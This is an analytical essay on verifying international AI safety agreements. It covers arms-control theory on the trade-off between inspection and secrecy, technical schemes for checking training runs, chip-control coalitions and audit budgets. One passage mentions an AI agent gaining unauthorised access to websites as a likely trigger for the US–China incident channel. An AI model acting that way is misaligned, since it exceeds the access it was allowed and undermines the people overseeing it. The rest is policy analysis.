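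Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states usually fail to limit their weapons because inspections would reveal information that could help an attacker. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also find out how to attack it. In Gan's model, what each country will pay limits monitoring. But Coe and Vaynman suspect that inspection budgets rarely prevent a deal, since they are usually tiny compared with the cost of arming or war.

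In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. The first state can admit inspectors, or it can stay closed and leave the other to rely on satellites and spies. A deal has to meet two requirements.

The transparency requirement is that cheating must not pay. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, k its cost, and G what the state would gain from the new weapons. Let τ be the chance that the other side notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. The deal creates a surplus, S, by sparing both sides the cost of arming or conflict, and the cheater loses its reward from that surplus if it is noticed or if it succeeds, because everyone then learns of the weapons. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, the requirement is

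[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·S ≥ λ·G − k

With the invented values λ = 10%, k = 0.1, G = 3 and S = 0.5, τ must be at least 33%. If λ were 15% and nothing else changed, τ would have to be at least 65%, so a state that can arm quickly needs much closer monitoring.

The security requirement is that the inspecting state must not learn so much from inspections that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. According to Coe and Vaynman, the deal can hold only if what the inspecting state could get by exploiting its access, plus what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, is no more than the total value the two have to share.

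A simplified example shows how the requirements can be incompatible. Suppose the deal is worth 6.5 to the inspecting state, while a conflict with a closed rival would be worth 5. The deal requires a detection probability of at least 33%. Satellites alone provide 10%, and inspections have to supply the rest. If every ten percentage points from inspections make conflict worth 0.5 more, the inspected state is safe up to a detection probability of 40%, so any level between 33% and 40% would work. If every ten points make conflict worth 0.8 more, the inspected state is safe only up to 29%, and no level of inspection satisfies both sides. If satellites alone reached 33%, the two states could make a deal without inspections.

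If inspections revealed nothing an adversary could use in a conflict, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could open up until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman also show that, without a deal, a state stays closed even when everyone knows it is arming, to protect its position in a conflict. So a refusal to admit inspectors is not in itself good evidence that a state is hiding weapons.

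### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, nearly always at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that guarded him and had concealed the programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to inspectors' requests would endanger the regime.

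These recordings are unusually direct evidence of a government's motive, but the case is weaker evidence that a deal was otherwise available. Iraq also had weapons to hide at first, concealing most of its biological weapons programme for several years after the 1991 Gulf War, and it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman believe the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off, but this assumes Washington would have accepted a disarmed Saddam.

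Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried about what Japan might learn about the Philippines' defences.

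This comparison is informative because the same governments reached different results for different weapons in the same period. Inspections were also technically possible, since the Allies had used them in defeated Germany and thought they worked. But the naval treaties fit the theory less well after they were signed. Espionage was good enough to make a treaty possible, but according to the historians whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations.

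During the Cold War, the United States first proposed that INF Treaty inspectors could go anywhere at any time. It later decided it couldn't accept this itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, it proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence more than military strength.

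Of the three cases, this is probably the best test, because the same two countries negotiated over the same missiles and succeeded once they found a less revealing method. However, the Soviet leadership also changed between the two rounds, and a government that wanted a treaty for other reasons might have convinced itself that inspections were safe. This would fit Krass's view that Soviet consent to inspections mattered mainly as a sign that the Soviets wanted to cooperate.

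### Why some technologies are harder to inspect than others

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They rate each technology on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and inspectors have to look more closely when it is low. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and a close look reveals more about other things when it is high.

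The paper applies the scales to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time. The table gives examples of what happened in each category.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: limits with few obstacles | Warships: limits checked by each state's own intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites from the 1970s: no limits on the weapons |

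Vaynman and Volpe call the last category a dead zone. Of the five technologies in it, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

Inspectors have to go inside nuclear plants because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. States can accept such intrusive inspections because inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no concern about secrets beyond the nuclear industry.

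Harmless spacecraft became harder to tell from weapons as satellites found more uses. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States couldn't find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

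The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in the SALT I agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that missiles had also become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because both countries had moved their missiles into underground silos while the rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both explanations can be true, but the second suggests that states can make monitoring less intrusive by changing how they build and deploy a technology.

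### Where do AI data centres belong?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. An inspector might have to examine a system's code to learn whether it was military, and because AI will be part of so many other systems, the inspection could also expose weapons and commercial products. Most data centres seem to fall into the dead zone too, since the same machines can run permitted and forbidden work, and a large operator may hold confidential data for banks, hospitals and government departments.

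AI could arguably be placed differently, because an agreement doesn't have to cover all of it. It could limit only very large training runs on specialised chips. If states kept that work in dedicated civilian buildings, inspectors would still have to go inside to see what the chips were doing, but they would find few unrelated secrets there. The sites would then resemble nuclear plants. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections cause less alarm.

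This works only if the separation lasts. It would fail if developers spread training across ordinary data centres, or if armed forces ran secret work on the same chips. The nuclear comparison also leaves out the value of the model. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, which isn't possible with enriched uranium. So dedicated training sites plausibly belong with nuclear plants, while data centres with many kinds of customer belong in the dead zone.

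Even simple measurements can reveal secrets. According to Harack and colleagues, someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second may be able to extract secret data from it. Measuring total power use over longer periods is much safer and still shows roughly how much computing took place. A register of chip locations would help inspectors, but an enemy could also use it to choose targets. Harack and colleagues suggest putting some military chips in sealed, monitored containers that their owner could move to undisclosed places.

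Innocence is also harder to prove than a capability. A state can show that it has a powerful model by running it, but to show that it has none, it may have to open many sites and account for most of its chips, which reveals far more.

### When honest members are accused

Coe and Vaynman's main model has no false alarms, though they note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common. To see why, suppose the other members wrongly sanction an honest state with probability q, and the sanction does it harm F. If membership is worth B to the state after subtracting the burden of complying, the state is better off joining only if B is greater than qF.

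The penalty must also be large enough to deter cheating. Suppose a cheater gains g and receives the same sanction with probability p. Unlike in the earlier deterrence formula, it keeps the gain even if the others catch it. Complying is then at least as good as cheating if (p − q)F ≥ g. Putting the two conditions together, the penalty has to satisfy

g/(p − q) ≤ F < B/q

For example, if B = 0.3, g = 1.8, p = 50% and q = 5%, the penalty must be at least 4 and less than 6. A penalty of 10 would deter cheating more strongly, but an honest state would stay out because it would expect to lose 0.5 from false sanctions, more than the 0.3 it gains from membership.

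Inspectors could catch more cheats by acting on weaker evidence, but they would also accuse more honest states. If weaker evidence raised p to 60% and q to 10%, the penalty would have to be at least 3.6 to deter cheating and less than 3 to keep honest members from leaving, so no penalty would work. If better evidence instead halved q to 2.5% and left p at 50%, any penalty from 3.8 up to 12 would work.

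Most accusations may be false even when the tests are fairly accurate. If one state in 50 cheats, and inspectors again accuse 50% of cheating states and 5% of compliant ones, they will correctly accuse 1% of all states and wrongly accuse 4.9%. About five in six accusations will be false. Governments that know this will hesitate to impose a heavy penalty based on one accusation.

Members can reduce false sanctions by treating an alarm as a reason to look more closely. But an honest state then has to reveal more secrets to clear its name, and if it refuses, the others may take the refusal as proof of guilt. Senior American officials interpreted Iraq's obstruction this way, although some intelligence analysts had pointed out that Saddam might be protecting himself.

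### How to check a claim without seeing the secrets

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complies. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and Iraq had reason not to. Harack and colleagues describe a system in which computers would do much of this work. Suppose an operator claims that a training run stayed below an agreed limit:

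1. During the run, trusted hardware calculates short codes from the operator's data, software and model, and sends only the codes to the verifier.
2. The operator later takes encrypted copies of the files to a data centre that both states have built, inspected and secured together.
3. Computers there check that the files match the codes and then run the verifier's tests.
4. Only the results leave the building. The verifier never sees the model's weights or the customers' work, and the operator never sees the tests, so it can't prepare a model to pass them.

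There are two ways to produce the codes. The first is confidential computing, a chip feature that isolates a calculation so that even the machine's operators can't read it, but can show others which software ran. The second uses the devices on network cables described earlier. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could use both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two separate systems.

The table shows how developed each part was when Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025. The last column lists the main things states would still have to take on trust.

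| Part | Status in 2025 | Remaining trust |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Already in some leading AI chips | That the chip's maker left no hidden access, since nobody can fully check a finished advanced chip without destroying it |
| Network devices | Based on mature techniques, but with open questions about large-scale use | That inspectors have found every other way for data to leave |
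| Jointly checked data centre | A design | That neither state can break in or smuggle data out |
| Secret tests | Possible in principle | That a test does only what the verifier claims |

The individual techniques are therefore much better established than the complete system. The trust problem is also uneven. If the chips were American, China would have to trust a product it couldn't fully inspect, and the United States would have the same problem if they were Chinese. Network devices would lessen this problem, because the two countries could build them together.

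Security against hackers is another weakness. Harack and colleagues cite a RAND study which found that few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. They add that no civilian AI data centre is thought to meet this standard, and that reaching it would take years. A jointly run building that holds both countries' most valuable models would be an obvious target. The system also doesn't cover data centres that a state hasn't declared.

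### Would governments accept it?

Harack and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that at least one version could work within a few years, if governments made a serious effort. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House report, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider enforceable agreements currently politically untenable for both the United States and China. They write that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrict its own industry through a treaty.

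They give no source for the claim about China, so it is best read as their judgment of Beijing's position. The claim may also not apply to the system above, in which no outsider reads the weights. But encrypted copies of the weights would still have to enter a building that a rival helps run, and a cautious government might well count that as access. Outside access to models is sensitive even within one country. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* treats it as a security risk, with theft and tampering among the dangers.

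Wilkinson and colleagues point out that competition rewards secrecy and speed, which gives AI companies a commercial incentive to resist verification. They also doubt that governments have the staff or computers to examine models independently.

The two reports disagree less than they seem to. Harack and colleagues ask what states could build, but accept that nothing will happen without political will. Wilkinson and colleagues ask what governments would agree to now, but think a crisis could change the answer and recommend more investment in technology for governing AI hardware. They disagree about whether governments object mainly to revealing secrets or to being limited at all. Better technology can address the first objection but does little about the second, and governments have no working system they could use to test which matters more.

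### Inspectors or research?

An inexpensive monitoring system may be worthless if the inspected state refuses it. In the earlier example, where every ten points of detection raise the value of conflict by 0.8, hiring more inspectors can't help, because they would raise both the risk of detection and the loss of secrets. Research that reduced the 0.8 to 0.5 would make an agreement possible, and could be worth nearly as much as the agreement itself.

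Rivals may be able to share some of this work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that research on verification mechanisms may be particularly well suited to cooperation. Working together would also let each side check for hidden weaknesses in equipment it would later have to allow into its own data centres.

The argument for research is much weaker when there is little to hide. An auditor who checks payments into a joint research fund learns almost nothing of military value, so the members can hire another auditor if the first one misses too much.

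## Which arrangements suit which AI agreements?

Public reporting is probably enough for promises to fund safety research. A limit on frontier training needs inspectors, because one hidden run could do lasting harm before anyone responded. For many obligations between these extremes, members could use trade restrictions instead of some inspections. As of early December 2026, governments have agreed only to talk and exchange some information, and none of the main arrangements lets one country check another's AI development.

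### What can today's arrangements observe?

In September 2026, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could learn a lot about a company's models, but the company hires them, and the announced milestones don't include sending their findings to other governments.

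The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which make the same two promises, though the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says AI. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. Under these arrangements, each side would learn only what the other chose to tell it.

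Even the incident channel depends on monitoring that neither country has fully built. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He expects one trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. A government could use such a channel to explain an accident, but the channel wouldn't reveal a violation that the government wanted to hide.

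At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

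China's proposal for a global body has gone further on paper. In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Under the founding agreement, as described by international law professor Magliveras (2026), WAICO will help members build AI capacity, coordinate their rules and technical standards, and share good practice. The agreement doesn't list checking compliance among WAICO's functions, and it excludes military AI.

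National AI safety institutes can observe more, but only about models they have access to. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. They can test how a model behaves, but they can't find a model or data centre that nobody has told them about. The British institute has also said that its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

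### Pledges and pooled research

Suppose ten states each promise $100 million a year for joint safety research, and publish what they pay and what the money buys. A $5 million annual audit would pay for itself if it recovered 5% of one member's share. Beyond the audit, the members could accept some late payments and a little safety-washing, since the fund would still finance most of the research. The fund would cover the audit, and states with large AI industries would probably pay the most.

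This works best when each state's share is clear. WAICO's Council will set annual contributions using the Universal Postal Union's ten classes and its additional class for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider each member's ability to pay. With published contributions like these, anyone can see who is in arrears without sending an inspector. But members who see others in arrears may start to pay less themselves, as players did in the public-goods experiments.

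WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals if its Council approves and the gift doesn't distort its purposes. A safety research fund could accept such gifts to spread the cost, although companies might prefer to finance research that also improves their products.

Auditors need some independence even for cheap checks like these. Under the White House accord, an auditor depends on the company for its next contract and so has a reason to be lenient. A research fund could avoid this by choosing and paying the auditors itself.

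The arrangement fails if states rely on it for a goal that a single secret violation could defeat. A government could publish accurate accounts of its safety spending and still be training a forbidden model in a building the accounts didn't mention.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or AI projects. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether its oversight met international standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The proposal borrows from the international bodies for aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which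 publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

Exclusion reduces the need for monitoring in two ways. It gives outsiders a reason to join, which monitoring alone rarely does, and nobody needs inspectors to know who is outside. It also makes members more reluctant to lose their certificates. Suppose a government saves c by enforcing the rules laxly and loses v in trade if the organisation withdraws its certificate. If it keeps the savings either way, it does at least as well by enforcing the rules properly when the chance of losing the certificate is at least

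p = c/v

If lax enforcement saves a state $1 billion and decertification costs it $10 billion, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If decertification costs only $1.5 billion, the chance has to be at least 67%. If it costs $0.8 billion, no amount of monitoring will work, and the state would gain by staying outside the agreement.

The organisation would monitor laws, regulators and a sample of the regulators' decisions, so it would tolerate some violations by individual companies as long as the national regulator dealt with them. National governments would pay for most of the oversight. If countries imposed trade restrictions, importers and exporters would bear much of the cost, including their own.

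Certification would probably work best on medium-sized economies that sell a lot to members and depend on imported chips. It would be much weaker against the United States or China, because they have large home markets and other countries would be reluctant to cut them off. The import ban would also be hard to apply, because customs officers can't tell from looking at a car whether an uncertified AI system helped design it, and online services don't pass through customs.

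Another problem is the time it takes to certify a country or withdraw its certificate. If a regulator neglects its work for six months, the risk of an accident rises, but the organisation may still be able to correct the problem. Six months could be most of the time available to respond to a secret breakout, though. Scholefield and colleagues report that Trager's group suggested a training threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. A certificate might show that a country has a competent regulator for runs above that size, but it can't show that the government has no secret project of its own.

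### A coalition of states that control the chips

A few governments could monitor much of the world's AI hardware without waiting for a global treaty. The most advanced chips depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, so these four governments could register chips at the factory and allow sales only to buyers who accept inspections. They would leave small clusters and older chips largely unmonitored, and outsiders would benefit from the lower risk without helping to pay for the monitoring. Tolerating this free-riding seems reasonable, because a larger group would take longer to reach an agreement and most potential members have few chips to monitor.

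The coalition's governments and chip companies would pay. Each has a large stake in the result, so each is less likely than a member of a 100-state group to wait for someone else to act. The coalition could later admit large buyers on condition that they open their data centres.

Recent American policy shows the strength of this approach and its main weakness. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. One government could therefore change the terms of access to chips in five other countries within a few days.

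But the rule is part of a competition with China, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That timing fits preserving an American lead much better than keeping dangerous models from anyone. If a safety coalition had the same members, an excluded state might well regard it as a cartel. Brazil, one of the five countries that the new rule covers, is also a founding signatory of WAICO.

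Denying chips to a country also encourages it to make its own. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it may still buy under licence because it is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind, but he said so while defending American policy. If China succeeded, the coalition could no longer keep count of Chinese chips or use its main threat, which is to cut off the supply.

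Including China in the coalition would solve that problem, but the two main rivals would then have to let each other inspect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement that researchers at MIRI published in 2025, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that even a coalition of the two leaders would need to extend the limit to outsiders before long.

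### An inspected limit on frontier training

Both the MIRI draft and the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would have outsiders check on large training runs, but they differ on what happens above the compute threshold.

| | MIRI draft agreement | Conditional AI safety treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training above the threshold | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Permitted unless auditors find the risk unacceptable |
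| What outsiders check | Where chips are, what they compute, and whether researchers are doing forbidden work | Models, information security and the developer's governance |
| Who is in charge | A council that begins with the United States and China | An international network of AI safety institutes |
| What the agreement leaves alone | Runs below 10²² FLOP | Runs below its threshold |

Compliance with the MIRI draft is easier to judge, because once inspectors have established that a training run used 10²⁵ FLOP, nobody has to debate whether the model is dangerous. But the draft is harder to accept, because its ban also covers many models that would do no harm. The draft defends this on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. It also argues that the limit has to come before the capability does, because once a dangerous model is finished, governments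 would have to control its everyday use as well as its training.

The conditional treaty would burden developers less if most models passed their audits, but its auditors would have a harder job. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations are an immature science, and that small changes in a test's wording can greatly affect the results. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. If auditors ordered a pause, the developer's government could argue that the test had measured the wrong thing. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to design tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts.

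The treaty also needs a safeguard against lenient auditors. If each national institute audited its own country's companies, a government could protect its industry by underfunding the institute or giving it too narrow a mandate. The members could reduce this risk by having foreign institutes repeat some of the audits.

The MIRI draft goes further and restricts research as well as training. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, faster than the halving assumed earlier in the discussion of costs. At that rate, a rule covering clusters of 16 H100s would have to cover a single H100 after two and a half years to remain equally strict. The draft would therefore prohibit research that makes frontier training more efficient. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to detect such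 research, and would check that permitted training runs didn't use unfamiliar methods. The draft estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

The ban on research is probably the hardest part of the draft agreement to verify, because a researcher working on an idea at home is harder to detect than a data centre that needs power and cooling. If the ban failed, members would have to keep lowering the compute threshold, at growing cost.

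Neither plan can rely on detection alone. By the draft's own account, its inspections wouldn't stop a state from breaking the limit openly, so it proposes export controls, sanctions and, if these fail, other measures to disrupt the project. The United States and China would probably have to pay for most of the monitoring, since each would want its own evidence about the other. The conditional treaty could put more of the cost on national institutes, at least for models that developers declare.

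The researchers who wrote the draft believed in 2025 that it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately, but that advances in AI would make it less effective. They also said the political will to implement it didn't exist. Trump's statement in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI suggests that it still doesn't.

### Which arrangement for which promise?

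The next table matches these arrangements to seven promises that states might make. The entries are judgements based on the earlier analysis, not on measurement.

| Promise | Harm from one shortfall | Who could cause it | Time to respond | Tolerate or monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay into a research fund | Less research, until someone makes up the money | Any member | A year or more | Tolerate small shortfalls and audit once a year |
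| Report serious incidents | Others repeat the failure or mistake it for an attack | Any large developer or its government | Hours to months | Tolerate late reports of minor incidents and investigate major ones |
| Regulate domestic developers | A higher risk of accidents | Any state with a capable developer | Months | Certify the country, check a sample and restrict trade |
| Control chip sales | A hidden stock of chips | A few manufacturers and many resellers | Months to years | Count chips at the factory and trace a sample |
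| Guard dangerous models | Thieves keep a copy for good | Anyone who holds a copy | Hours or days | Inspect in advance and help those who lack money |
| Obey a limit on frontier training | Possibly a catastrophe or a decisive lead | A few states now, more as algorithms improve | Months | Inspect continuously |
| Keep humans in military decisions | Possibly a war | Any armed force that uses AI | Perhaps minutes | Monitoring would be valuable, but states would probably refuse it |

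Monitoring can be impossible even when the case for it is strong, as with the last promise, the one Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen. Inspectors would have to examine military command systems, and even then a government could change the software after they left. The promise may still be worth making as a pledge, because it gives officers and officials in both countries something to cite when they argue against automation, but neither government should rely on the other's compliance.

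Dangerous models leave little time to respond, so inspectors have to arrive before anything goes wrong. An inspector who visits after a theft can only describe what happened. The members should therefore inspect security, such as who can copy the weights, and treat weak security as a shortfall even if nobody has exploited it yet.

One treaty could contain several of these promises and use a different arrangement for each. In the example of ten states with a research fund and a training limit, an accountant could check the fund while inspectors concentrated on the largest data centres. Separate penalties would also help, because members would never have to choose between ignoring a late payment and ending the training limit.

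### Should monitoring come before a treaty?

Governments should probably start building some monitoring equipment before they have a treaty, because it could take longer to develop than the agreement would last. In Gan's main example, two rivals can sustain a pause for less than 19 months, while meters built into chips might not be ready before 2032. If a crisis suddenly made both governments willing to accept limits, they would have to use whatever equipment already existed.

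Early preparation lets governments reach an agreement later without obliging them to. Suppose it costs $500 million and would let a future agreement start three years sooner. In the first case of the earlier cost model, monitoring saves the members about $3.8 billion a year after set-up costs, so the three years are worth $11.3 billion. Preparation is then worthwhile if the chance of an agreement is above 4.4%. If it would bring the agreement forward by only six months, the chance would have to be above 26%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the value of preparing depends as much on the time saved as on the chance of an agreement.

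Delay also makes the eventual task harder. The MIRI draft argues that governments probably don't have large secret AI data centres today but may build them once they see how much is at stake. More chips will also have spread around the world by then. The draft therefore includes a staged plan that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, which governments could adopt without first agreeing to a halt.

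Some of the monitoring would be useful even without a treaty. The United States needs to know where chips are in order to enforce its export rules, including the new ones on overseas data centres. National regulators could use incident reports and audits of their own companies, and Triolo's point about the US–China channel suggests that two governments need to have such reports before they can exchange them.

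These other uses also make a later treaty harder in one respect. If the United States first used location checks to keep chips from China, Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust the same checks in a joint agreement, and might reject them even if the equipment was ready. Involving Chinese engineers in the design from the start would reduce this risk, but it would make the equipment less attractive to the American officials who wanted it for export control.

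Governments could also build the wrong monitoring system. A register of large data centres would be little use if the eventual agreement covered research methods, and devices made for one generation of chips might not fit the next. This favours spending first on things that many agreements would need, such as chip records, trained inspectors and small prototypes. A full-scale secure data centre can wait until a rival has agreed to help build it. A prototype would also help show whether governments object mainly to revealing secrets or to the limits themselves.

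### What would current budgets buy?

The main safety institutes have small budgets compared with what monitoring a training limit would require. Britain's AI Security Institute says it receives about £66 million a year. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute, and Congress provided up to $10 million for the American one. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a current proposal would give it $84 million a year.

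None of these bodies inspects foreign data centres. But $84 million is a useful measure of what a modest programme could do, at the wages assumed earlier:

- It would keep five inspectors permanently at each of 56 sites.
- It would pay for two week-long visits a year by a team of five to each of about 1,100 sites.
- It would cover a small proof of concept for a highly secure data centre, with more than $30 million left over.

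A full-scale secure data centre would cost more than three years of the same budget. So $84 million a year would be a substantial sum for developing equipment and training people, but far less than the $1.5 billion a year needed for permanent inspectors at 1,000 sites.

The proposed CAISI budget is about 0.2% of the cost of building a one-gigawatt AI data centre, so cost is unlikely to stop governments from preparing. The shortage of specialists is a more serious limit, and CAISI would also have to keep doing its current job of testing models.

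### Would great powers veto the findings?

A great power could try to block an inspection, suppress the report, or prevent a penalty. The permanent members of the UN Security Council can already veto its resolutions, and neither the United States nor China is likely to join an AI agreement that lets other states punish it by majority vote.

Researchers at Uppsala University have proposed automatic triggers for inspections, which address the first of these dangers. Members would agree in advance on what starts an inspection, such as a large gap between a site's declared computing and its electricity use. If a site met one of these conditions, inspectors would go without waiting for a vote. The host could still refuse them entry, but refusing an inspection it had agreed to would be harder to explain than a diplomatic objection to a new one.

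The triggers would have to be fairly precise. If a body reviewed 1,000 sites every month and the trigger went off by mistake in 0.5% of reviews, it would carry out 60 needless inspections a year. If each needed a team of five for a week, wages would total about $2.3 million. A 5% error rate would raise those figures to 600 inspections and about $23 million. Members could afford either, but honest operators would face ten times as many needless inspections at the higher rate. A violator who knew the trigger could stay just below it, so the body would still need some random inspections.

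Automatic triggers can't determine what happens after a finding. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by supporting independent verification by the United States and China. If the two disagreed in the council, each would still have its own evidence and could respond alone. A veto would therefore do little damage to an agreement between two powers that deter each other with the threat of retaliation, but much more to one that relied on joint sanctions or on small states without their own intelligence services.

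WAICO will have no formal veto. Its Council seeks consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds majority of the members who vote. If all 29 original signatories become members, the minimum quorum of 20 could pass a decision with 14 votes if nobody abstained, or 13 by Magliveras's count. But such a vote would not give anyone the right to enter a Chinese or American data centre. States that want both majority rule and access to data centres will probably have to choose between them.

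### Would developers move to countries outside the agreement?

Partial agreements can push dangerous work into places with looser rules. Suppose ten developers each run a 1% risk of a serious accident per year, or about 10% in total. An agreement cuts the risk to 0.1% for each developer that stays. If two of the ten move to a non-party and still run a 1% risk each, the total falls to 2.8%. But if three move and looser rules lead them to take a 3% risk each, the total is 9.7%, almost as high as without the agreement.

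How many would move depends on what they need to take with them. A developer that depends on a 100 MW data centre would have to find the power, the chips and several hundred million dollars for a new building. The coalition would have time to notice and could refuse to sell the chips. Researchers can move much more easily, and so can companies that rent computing power from abroad. Relocation would therefore weaken a limit on very large training runs less than it would weaken a ban on research.

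Members could also apply the rules to their own companies wherever they operate. The American chip rule of November 2026 exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, so they can keep building data centres in the five countries without a licence. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to keep chips from China, but it leaves a gap if the rule is judged as a safety measure, because a training limit would have to cover those data centres too.

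The MIRI draft suggests offering other outsiders security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join, and using sanctions and visa bans if these rewards aren't enough. Starting with the rewards seems better because, judging by WAICO's stated purposes, many of its members joined partly to get access to AI. A coalition that only restricted chips would give them another reason to look to China.

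An agreement can be worth making before every country joins, even if some developers relocate. In the example above, the agreement is useful as long as fewer than about three of the ten developers leave for the loosest jurisdiction. The risk of relocation is a reason to monitor where the chips go from the first day, including to countries that have made no commitments.

### Could members abuse the monitoring?

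A monitoring body would hold information and powers that its members might misuse. A government could use the information to spy on its rivals or choose military targets, and it could deny a certificate to protect its own companies from a foreign competitor. American chip policy already mixes security with commerce, so affected states would be right to take these possibilities seriously.

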